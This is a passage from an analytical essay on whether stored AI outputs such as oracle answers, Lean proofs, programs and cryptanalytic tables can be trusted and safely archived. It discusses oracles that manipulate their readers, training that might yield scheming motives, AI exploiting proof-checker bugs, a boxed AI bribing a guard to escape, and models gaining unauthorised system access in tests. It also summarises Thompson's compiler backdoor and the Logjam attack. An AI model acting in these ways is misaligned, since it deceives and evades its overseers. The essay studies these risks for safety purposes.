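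One contest entry accidentally made the oracle's reward depend once more on how a reader responds to its answers. When the device erases an answer, a person answers the same question, with the oracle's help on smaller parts of it, and a program rewards the oracle for matching the person. A commenter pointed out that the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument for repeating that same argument. The person would repeat it, so the two answers would match perfectly.

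### Messages from the predicted world

An oracle can also pass on a harmful message without any motive of its own. One contest entrant proposed asking the counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message that its users would send to their past selves after a week without its answer. The entrant then saw that if a hostile AI appeared during that week, it might write the message, and an accurate oracle would reproduce it. If people kept passing such messages back from week to week, the message could come from an AI that appears decades later.

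To reduce the danger, the entrant and other participants suggested asking only about short periods, or only about texts from a small and secure research group. They also suggested that whenever the device erases an answer covering *N* days, everyone could stop using oracles for *N* days, which would break the chain of messages. Another defence is that the hostile AI would have to put effort in its own world into a message that only has effects in another.

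These measures stop messages from travelling back through a chain of predictions, but a hostile AI that appears within the period covered by a single question could still write the answer. The entrant concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that give long answers, though another commenter thought this was too sweeping. The danger is small while a hostile AI is unlikely to appear within the predicted week, but it grows as one becomes more likely, which is also when people would most want advice. An archive can largely avoid this danger by holding proofs and measurements instead of predicted messages.

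### Whether training produces the intended motive

Both oracle designs specify which answers earn a reward, but they don't guarantee that a trained system will aim for that reward. This is the hardest objection to answer. A commenter on *Contest* argued that researchers can't conclude a system won't manipulate people just because manipulation earns no reward. They would have to show that training finds a system that doesn't manipulate.

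Rubi and Johannes explain that many different systems could score equally well in training on historical data, in which the oracle's answers never affected anything. One might answer each question as accurately as it can. Another might maximize its total accuracy over its lifetime by steering people into asking a rapid stream of easy questions. A third might minimize its total error by trying to stop people from asking anything. Rubi and Johannes know of no reliable test that distinguishes these systems.

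*Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI* is more optimistic. A capable AI writing code might understand that a hidden program for copying itself would help it do better on later tasks, and that sabotaging pesticide plants would increase the number of insects. The essay predicts that both facts would have almost no influence on what the AI writes, because training never rewarded it for either. It adds that training tends to destroy complicated machinery that doesn't improve the score. Training also adjusts an AI's parameters directly, whereas evolution, which gave people motives that differ from its "goal" of spreading genes, acts on brains only indirectly.

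This is a good reason to expect that long-term motives won't appear without some cause, but it doesn't show that training would remove a motive that doesn't affect the score. Later developments have weakened two of the essay's other assumptions. It says that nobody runs an AI's text during training, but developers now train models on tasks that involve running what the models write. It also assumes that a human-level AI probably couldn't carry out a serious hostile act that brings a benefit within hours, but Claude models have since gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

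Rubi and Johannes also see some reason for reassurance, because training may favour honest reporting as the simpler method. Reporting an estimate honestly takes fewer steps than working out the estimate and then the report that would score best. In one of their examples, a forecast of either 80 or 30 per cent would prove accurate if made. A system that maximises its score would choose 80 per cent, while an honest one would have no reason to favour either.

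Shutting the system down helps against some of these motives more than others. A system that wants easy questions gains nothing from them once its owners have deleted it, unless its answers persuade people to build it again. A system that cares about the state of the world can still get what it wants after it is deleted, and if it expects deletion, the archive is its last chance to influence anything.

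### A predictor with no stake in its answers

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to avoid training a system that pursues rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out their plan for a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The system has no lasting goals and keeps no memory between questions. Each question has one correct probability given the data and the theories, so the system should have nothing to choose. They acknowledge that a user could still build an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do and then doing it, much as Tallinn's internet program did with its predictor.

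*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the plan into a formal argument. "Disinterested" here means that the predictor has no stake in which outcomes its answers bring about. The paper places two main requirements on the predictor's training.

Developers must label every training record either as an established fact or as something that someone said. If a Flat Earth group writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, developers record only that the group wrote this. The predictor has to infer separately whether the claim is true. The labels should also stop the predictor from picking up human drives, because it treats a person's stated wish to survive as evidence about that person instead of as text to imitate.

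The other requirement is that training use a fixed set of data and never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Even choosing between two saved versions by how accurate their published forecasts were would break this requirement. Developers can still add those outcomes to the data for a later predictor.

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this predictor can predict the effects of its own answers. It could predict that the bank will probably fail if someone publishes a forecast giving a 99 per cent chance of failure. If several different forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses between them using written rules that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm.

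Heitzig would remove even that choice by having the oracle report a range. Suppose the startup has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. On Heitzig's figures, announcing 40 per cent lowers the chance to 31 per cent, announcing 31 lowers it to 23, and so on towards 10. The oracle would therefore report "10 to 40 per cent". Heitzig proves that the true chance stays within this range after people read it, as long as announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing the single values inside it. A fixed rule determines the answer, so the system has no choice to make, but the founder gets a vaguer forecast.

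### Accurate forecasts that still steer

Bengio and colleagues show why accuracy isn't enough with a random walk in which the published forecast sets the odds of each move up or down. If the predictor announces any chance of moving up between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could announce 75 per cent whenever the position is below 50, and 25 per cent whenever it is above. Starting from 0, the position would reach 50 in about 100 steps, and every forecast along the way would be accurate.

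To prevent this, training must treat futures alike if they are mirror images and equally likely in advance. A predictor with this symmetry gives the same chance of moving up from 10 as of moving down from −10. The steering predictor lacks the symmetry because it gives a 75 per cent chance of moving up at both positions. But a predictor that pulls the position towards 0 has it, since 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A partly trained predictor may lack the symmetry that ideal predictions have, so the requirement is only that training must not favour either direction.

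### The safety argument and its gaps

Training never finishes perfectly, so Bengio and colleagues also estimate the risk that it produces a dangerous predictor. They assume a guardrail, which uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if its answers would still add more than an acceptable amount of risk with the guardrail in place. They prove that, at any point in training:

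chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they imagine sorting all the randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are from ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

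The proof is short, and almost everything depends on whether R and C are small. C should be small because nothing in training points towards dangerous predictors. For R, they give the example of a guardrail that checks a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users seriously, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is

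0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues call the 1 per cent figure illustrative and say that their theorem doesn't require mistakes to be independent. But the example does, and neural networks rarely make independent mistakes. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the share of such predictors might be closer to 1 per cent than to 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. They haven't shown that R is small for any particular harm. They suggest searching trained predictors for dangerous ones, which could show that R is too large but not prove that it is small.

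The argument also covers only harms that need many coordinated mistakes or very large ones. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, so a single faulty drug design could fall outside it. The paper leaves out deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact. It describes what data labelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished method.

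The guardrail judges an answer by the situation in which someone wants to release it, but people may read a stored answer years later, when the same information carries a different risk. Many answers that are acceptable individually could also be harmful together, and Bengio and colleagues say developers must check for this separately.

The predictor also gives probabilities, but people usually want an archive to contain designs. To find a promising molecule, someone would have to get an estimate for each of a million candidates and keep the one with the highest, which would bring back the overrating described earlier.

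## What checking a stored result can establish

People can check some kinds of stored output so thoroughly that the producer's motives stop mattering, but with other kinds they still have to rely on their own judgement, even after a year of reading.

| Stored output | How people can check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small table | Check every entry | The rule that defines a correct entry |
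| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | The checker, or the match between the formal statement and the intended one |
| Program | Verify particular properties of that program | Properties nobody stated, or the software that compiles and runs it |
| Plan for people to follow | Read it and judge | Almost anything, including how people will react |

A simple program can check every row of a chess endgame table, even if there are millions. Suppose a row lists a win in 5 moves for the player to move, counting both sides' moves. Some legal move must then lead to a row where the opponent loses in 4, and none may lead to a quicker loss. Similar rules cover losses and draws. If every row follows these rules, all the way back to checkmate, the table is correct regardless of who filled it in.

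Checking only a sample gives much weaker protection against a producer that hides bad entries. If one entry in 10,000 is bad, 300 random checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

### How a proof checker removes the need for trust

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone who doubts that 8,051 has factors can multiply 83 by 97, and it makes no difference who suggested those numbers. Formal proofs extend this advantage to theorems in general. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the process works like this:

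1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language.
2. The producer writes a proof, which may use theorems already in Lean's library.
3. A program called the elaborator expands the proof until every step is explicit.
4. A smaller program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from Lean's fixed rules and that together they prove the statement.

People also check that the file adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

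Whether a proof checker's kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on how the producer found it. A valid proof from a hostile AI is as good as one from an honest mathematician, and anyone can repeat the check decades after the producer is gone.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines, or 25,000 lines a year. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. A year later, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and had taken 11 days.

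### Theorems that almost nobody has read

OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as the claim that it can be extremely hard to satisfy many constraints at once, even approximately. For example, suppose each node of a network needs a colour, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Even if some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules, there may be no fast way to find one that obeys 1 per cent.

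Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for the main claims about one component, and it pieced them together from all over the paper. People can therefore confirm that the theorem is true without a running AI, though even an expert may need one to understand why.

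In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat sides, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. Getting from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner means travelling along at least three edges. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, explains that the conjecture limited the length of the shortest route between any two corners to some polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides.

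People can't check the disproof by examining a shape that breaks the limit. An AI told the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts that the smallest one OpenAI's method constructs has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the result because it has a Lean certificate, though she had not looked at the proof.

Mathematicians now treat results from the same producer differently depending on whether the proof assistant Lean has checked them. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a claim about shapes equivalent to a sphere, in two ways. One follows a programme that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop, but only the other had a Lean proof. Morrison (2026) joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the first might be "nonsense" for that reason.

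So far, the retractions fit this attitude. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted over a sign error. This is weak evidence, because even if Lean made no difference, there would be about a 17 per cent chance (0.55³) that all three lacked Lean code. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a sign error in any step it checked.

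### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program and can contain mistakes. The Collatz conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the conjecture that Lean accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. An invalid expression in that part allowed the file to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

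Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the file too. The copy in use was a week old and had a different bug, which happened to let the same invalid expression through. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel within an hour of the kernel bug being reported.

This qualifies the earlier claim that a Lean proof's score is nearly free of error. A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on such a bug while trying to prove a theorem. But if developers reward an AI for files that Lean accepts, an exploit earns the same reward as a valid proof, and a strong search is more likely to find one.

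The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) doubts that extra checkers help much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection, although the researcher found these mistakes by deliberately searching for them, not in a proof that people had believed.

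By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, so people can check a proof with five. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of containing a bug that a determined search could exploit. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five do is

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

The real chance is probably higher because the kernels share parts of their design. One of them, lean4lean, had copied the faulty section from the official kernel and had the same bug in July.

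Software around the kernel can also mislead people. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying blue check marks beside a very short, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) traces this to a bug outside the kernel, in how Lean cut up strings of text. An archive should therefore record which checkers and versions accepted a proof, so that later readers can run newer ones.

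### Proving the wrong statement

A perfect checker would still only confirm the statement it was given. Xena shows a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the statement.

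An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately put one in a Lean statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The flawed statement tested for a difference of 0 instead of equality, so it could accept 3 + 3 as a match for 20, because 6 − 20 is 0. All six kernel checks accepted the proof of this statement, although 3 and 3 was the wrong pair for all but one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested.

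Reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. At 200 lines a day, a person would need about 178 years to read the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, while Xena's version of the statement takes two lines. But some statements depend on long definitions. Xena reports that a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, which would take about a month to read at the same pace. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully.

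Sometimes the Lean code covers less than the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Lean's check of a formal proof also doesn't cover the explanation that people read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI translating a written proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. It reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, didn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but an engineer who borrows a step from the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it.

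Operators can reduce this risk by having people write and review the formal statement before the producer starts. The producer then can't choose a convenient misreading, though it may still exploit one that the reviewers missed.

### Yudkowsky's exception for proofs

In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said he would be extremely interested if an AI that only proved theorems could save the world, provided nobody needed the theorems explained. He said he still wouldn't know how to build such an AI safely, but he thought building one would immediately become the obvious line of research.

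He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A fairly shallow system might be enough to produce the proof, because it could learn a huge number of proof patterns by setting itself problems, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

The condition about explanations matters because the producer can influence the world through people who read its proof. If people see only the checker's verdict, the producer can convey only one bit to them, "accepted" or "rejected". A proof they study can carry far more information, and they may have to ask a running AI what it means, as Moshkovitz did.

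Yudkowsky doubted that such a task would be enough, because there are no such aliens. He wanted an act that would stop other people from building a destructive AI, and he saw little overlap between producing a checkable proof and helping to make AI safe. The 2026 results support the exception more than they resolve his doubt. AI systems have produced hundreds of proofs that people can use without trusting the systems, but none of these theorems prevents anyone from building a dangerous AI.

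### Programs and Thompson's compiler

A program is harder to check than a proof because what matters is how it behaves when it runs. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general test can exist for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. If one could, it could also tell whether any calculation that touches no files ever finishes, by checking a program that does the calculation and then deletes a file. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for every calculation. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could examine every state a program might reach. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

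Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular program, and researchers have verified some properties of collision-avoidance networks. The usual method is to write the program so that a proof is possible and to reject any program without one. This excludes some safe programs, but that is acceptable for an archive.

Even then, people normally verify source code, the text that programmers write, while the computer runs a file that a compiler has translated from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, exploited this gap in a famous lecture, Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack had three steps:

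1. He changed a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew.
2. He made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes to any new copy of itself.
3. He compiled the altered compiler and then removed both changes from the source code.

After that, the clean source code kept producing a compromised compiler, which in turn produced a compromised login program. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* repeats the attack with Thompson's actual code. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they don't trust.

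That conclusion is slightly too strong. A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure from a later doctoral dissertation, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare that file with the suspect one. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the files should be identical. An archive that stores programs should therefore keep the source code and enough information for others to rebuild the compiled file independently.

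### A message from an unknown sender

In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Michael Hippke and John Learned (2018) ask whether people could make a message from an alien civilisation safe to read. Such a message is a stored output whose producer nobody can question. People could print plain text or a simple image on paper, and any harm would then have to come from its meaning. A longer message might need a computer to decompress or display it, and running the message's instructions for doing so would mean running the sender's code.

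Their extreme case is a message containing an AI that offers to answer questions. Even if people run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it, it could offer a guard a cure for a dying daughter. Hippke and Learned argue that if there is some chance of escape in every period, the AI will eventually get out. At 1 per cent a year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of escaping within a century:

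1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The argument depends on people leaving the AI running and on the yearly chance staying roughly the same. If the chance started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total could never exceed 2 per cent. The argument is therefore much stronger against a running AI than against a message that people read once on paper.

*Beyond the Beacon* (2026), a paper on how states and companies might compete over such a message, adds that an AI trained only on human material could produce a fluent but mistaken translation. Using another AI to inspect a strange file can therefore create false confidence.

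Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can certify a complex message from space as harmless, but they still strongly encourage people to read one because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. People building an archive are in a better position because they can choose its format. They can accept plain text, simple tables and Lean proofs, and refuse anything that has to run before they can read it.

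Lean files only partly meet this standard, because checking one can mean running code that comes with it. When Anthropic asked the blogger behind Xena to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger first put the files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete everything else on the machine.

### Using only outputs that come with a safety proof

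Since AI systems can now write long proofs easily, people could refuse to use any AI output that doesn't come with a machine-checked proof that it is safe. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the producer has to supply the proof and people only have to check it.

One of Lean's new kernels, con-leche, shows how this could work. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and a proof of its consistency, under heavy human supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so the kernel can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out a whole class of programming mistakes. In this case, the added safety didn't make the kernel slower, as con-leche needs only 69 per cent as many instructions as the official kernel to check Lean's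 main library.

The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler or the other software needed to run con-leche. To guard against bugs in that software, the developers used AI to translate the kernel into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. An error would then probably have to affect two unrelated compilers to go unnoticed.

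Con-leche was a favourable case because logicians already had an exact definition of what it should do. Checking an output that acts on the physical world also requires a formal definition of harm and a formal model of the part of the world where harm could occur. A hospital might ask an AI for software to control a drug pump, with a proof that it never delivers more than 5 millilitres an hour. The proof would depend on assumptions about the motor. If the motor sticks, the patient gets an overdose even though the proof is still valid. The proof also wouldn't show whether 5 millilitres an hour is safe. Bengio and colleagues' theorem about their predictor has the same limitation, because its safety bound depends on two quantities that nobody has shown to be small.

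A safety proof is much further off for plans that people are supposed to follow. A formal request to cure a disease would have to include everything people care about, and a proof would not cover anything the request left out. People can check a plan's arithmetic and facts, but they have to judge how patients, rivals and officials will react. If five reviewers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of overlooking a flaw, all five will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the producer chose the plan because it would get past reviewers, their mistakes are no longer independent, and all five may overlook the same flaw.

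## Harm people can do with correct stored results

Careful checking protects people from wrong answers, but it also makes harmful correct answers more useful. A burglar, for example, would prefer a list of combinations to safes that someone has already tested. Stored results can do harm even when they contain no mistakes and no AI is running, because a person can use them to do harm.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when it could cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists Bostrom's categories, and three of them matter for an archive. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from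 pointing to a potent fact, even one that people already know. An archive consists mostly of specific data, but its owners can create the other two hazards by what they say about it in public.

### One long computation, many quick breaks

Stored work can reduce the resources and skill a person needs when committing a harmful act. Code-breaking is the clearest case because researchers have measured the resources required.

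Suppose a cipher has a million possible keys. A code-breaker who has prepared nothing may have to try all of them for every message. Another might encrypt a common phrase under every key in advance and store the results. That code-breaker can find a key with a single lookup, but needs a table with a million entries. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a compromise:

1. Take a key, encrypt the phrase with it, and turn the result into another key by a fixed rule.
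2. Repeat this 100 times to make a chain, but store only the chain's first and last keys.
3. Make 100 such chains for each table, and 100 tables, each with a different rule.
4. To break a message later, apply the same steps to the intercepted text until they lead to a stored last key. Then go back to the start of that chain and work forward to the key that was used.

This takes about 10,000 stored chains and 10,000 steps for each message. Some chains overlap, so the tables miss some keys. For a cipher with N keys, and leaving out small factors:

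storage = steps per message = N^(2/3)

The preparation still takes about N steps, as many as trying every key once. Hellman applied the method to the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher of the time with about 7 × 10¹⁶ keys. He estimated that a machine costing about $4 million could prepare the tables in a year and then find 100 keys a day, at roughly $10 each. Finding one key by trying them all cost about $5,000. The same $4 million would have covered 800 of those searches, so the tables saved money only for someone with many keys to find.

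Thirty-five years later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that websites had given attackers this kind of opportunity. They studied Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Both computers use the same public prime and base. In a toy version, the prime is 23 and the base is 5. One computer picks a secret number, say 6, works out 5⁶ = 15,625, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 8. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and has to work back to the 6. With such a small prime, a table of 22 rows would give the secret number for every conversation that used the same prime and base.

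The primes used in practice are far too large for anyone to store a complete table of answers. But a code-breaker can compute and store the answers for a limited set of numbers, then derive any other answer from those. The stored set depends only on the prime, so it works against everyone who uses that prime.

In the 1990s, American export rules had limited some software to primes of 512 bits, or about 155 digits. When Adrian and colleagues scanned the web in March 2015, 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains still accepted them. Of those sites, 82 per cent used one and the same prime, which came built into a common web server program. The researchers called their attack Logjam and measured what it cost:

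| | Preparing for one prime | Each break afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 days | Typically 70 seconds (34 to 206) |
| Processor time | About 89,000 hours | About 10 minutes |

The stored result took up about 2.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. About 564,000 servers with valid certificates used the most common prime, so the week of preparation works out to about one second per server. An attacker with the file could skip the step that took the most computing, but still had to get between a browser and a server and make them use the short prime, which took some expertise.

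Someone can also use such a file without being able to make it. For a 1,024-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues estimated that preparation would take about 45 million years of processor time, which they thought a state could plausibly afford. Each break afterwards would take about 30 days of processor time, which a small company could rent. Anyone who stole the file would get most of the benefit of the state's investment.

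The browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. This made the stored tables useless against updated browsers, and nobody had to track down the copies. But an eavesdropper who had recorded an earlier connection that used a short prime could still decrypt it years later.

### A list of 40,000 molecules

Unlike the primes that browsers accept, the way a poison acts on the body can't be changed. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for drugs for rare diseases. A conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company to speak about how its work could be misused. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, normally used their software to find molecules that were active in the body without being toxic,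 but for the talk they had it look for toxic ones.

It produced about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons. Many were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than any of the known weapons they were compared with. Urbina said the work felt no different from designing drugs.

Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. They published a warning in 2022 without the operational details and briefed the White House science office. They said they could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to produce them again. Deleting a file protects people only if the file is hard to remake, and this one had taken less than a night, so the idea hazard (knowing how to generate the list) was greater than the data hazard (the list itself).

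Turning the list into a weapon would also take much more work than using the Logjam table to break a connection. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a search, but not that the molecules are toxic, because nobody made any of them. The software selected them by predicted toxicity, so its predictions were probably too high for the molecules at the top, as in the search through a million plans described earlier. The entries in the Logjam table, by contrast, were correct, and a computer could use them directly.

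Someone with a list of molecules still needs a laboratory to make them. Kosal, an expert quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, says that making and safely handling such compounds requires sophisticated chemistry, engineering and materials, and is harder still for new compounds whose properties nobody has studied. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what looked possible in theory. She thought new regulation could be premature until someone showed that the software made weapons easier to develop.

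Because of those obstacles, the list alone would probably not have enabled an amateur to make a weapon. They offer less protection against a state or a well-funded group, which may already have the laboratory and lack only candidates. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that getting so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

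In December 2026 two AI companies had to decide what to do with results that were more certain and potentially much more useful to an attacker. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered that part of the cryptography on which the internet relies is weaker than people had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they existed before anyone found them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

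The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without those safeguards, restricting access to the findings would achieve little, because a user might get a model to find the weaknesses again.

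Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, describes an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so cryptographers could learn from the published results without attackers gaining a way to break real systems.

The December statement keeps the data secret but creates a smaller hazard, because a rival who knows that a weakness exists has more reason to look for it. The companies had good reason to accept this, since few organisations would replace their cryptography years ahead of schedule without being told that something was wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

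Secrecy also can't protect data that someone has already copied. In an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. A bank that changes its cryptography in 2027 protects the messages it sends from then on, but not those an eavesdropper recorded in 2025. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends more on being able to switch algorithms quickly than on faith in any one of them.

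### Whether to slow the research

If storing findings like these is dangerous, companies could stop looking for them. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputes news reports that it asked for a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure that gives people time to repair their systems, but argues against slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. A pause also would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

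A calculation shows how much this depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose a hostile group has a 3 per cent chance each month of finding the same weakness by itself. If replacing the vulnerable cryptography takes two years, the chance that the group finds it first is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

If the replacement takes six months, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. If the companies had never looked, the group would have had the same 3 per cent chance each month, and the defenders might not have hurried.

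The calculation assumes that the companies' research has no effect on the hostile group's chances. But research also produces files that people can steal and more capable models that they can misuse, and a group far behind the leading companies might gain more from one theft than from years of its own work. Goldwasser's argument is therefore strongest if rivals are close behind. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't rest on those products. It is probably better to keep looking for weaknesses in systems already in use and withhold the details, provided that people replace the systems quickly.

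### Software flaws that wait for a fix

Repairs to ordinary software have lagged behind for years. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others published a letter about a "defenders' window", a period in which AI can help people fix weaknesses that have built up over years. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that they also expected attackers to use AI for more frequent and more complicated attacks in the months ahead.

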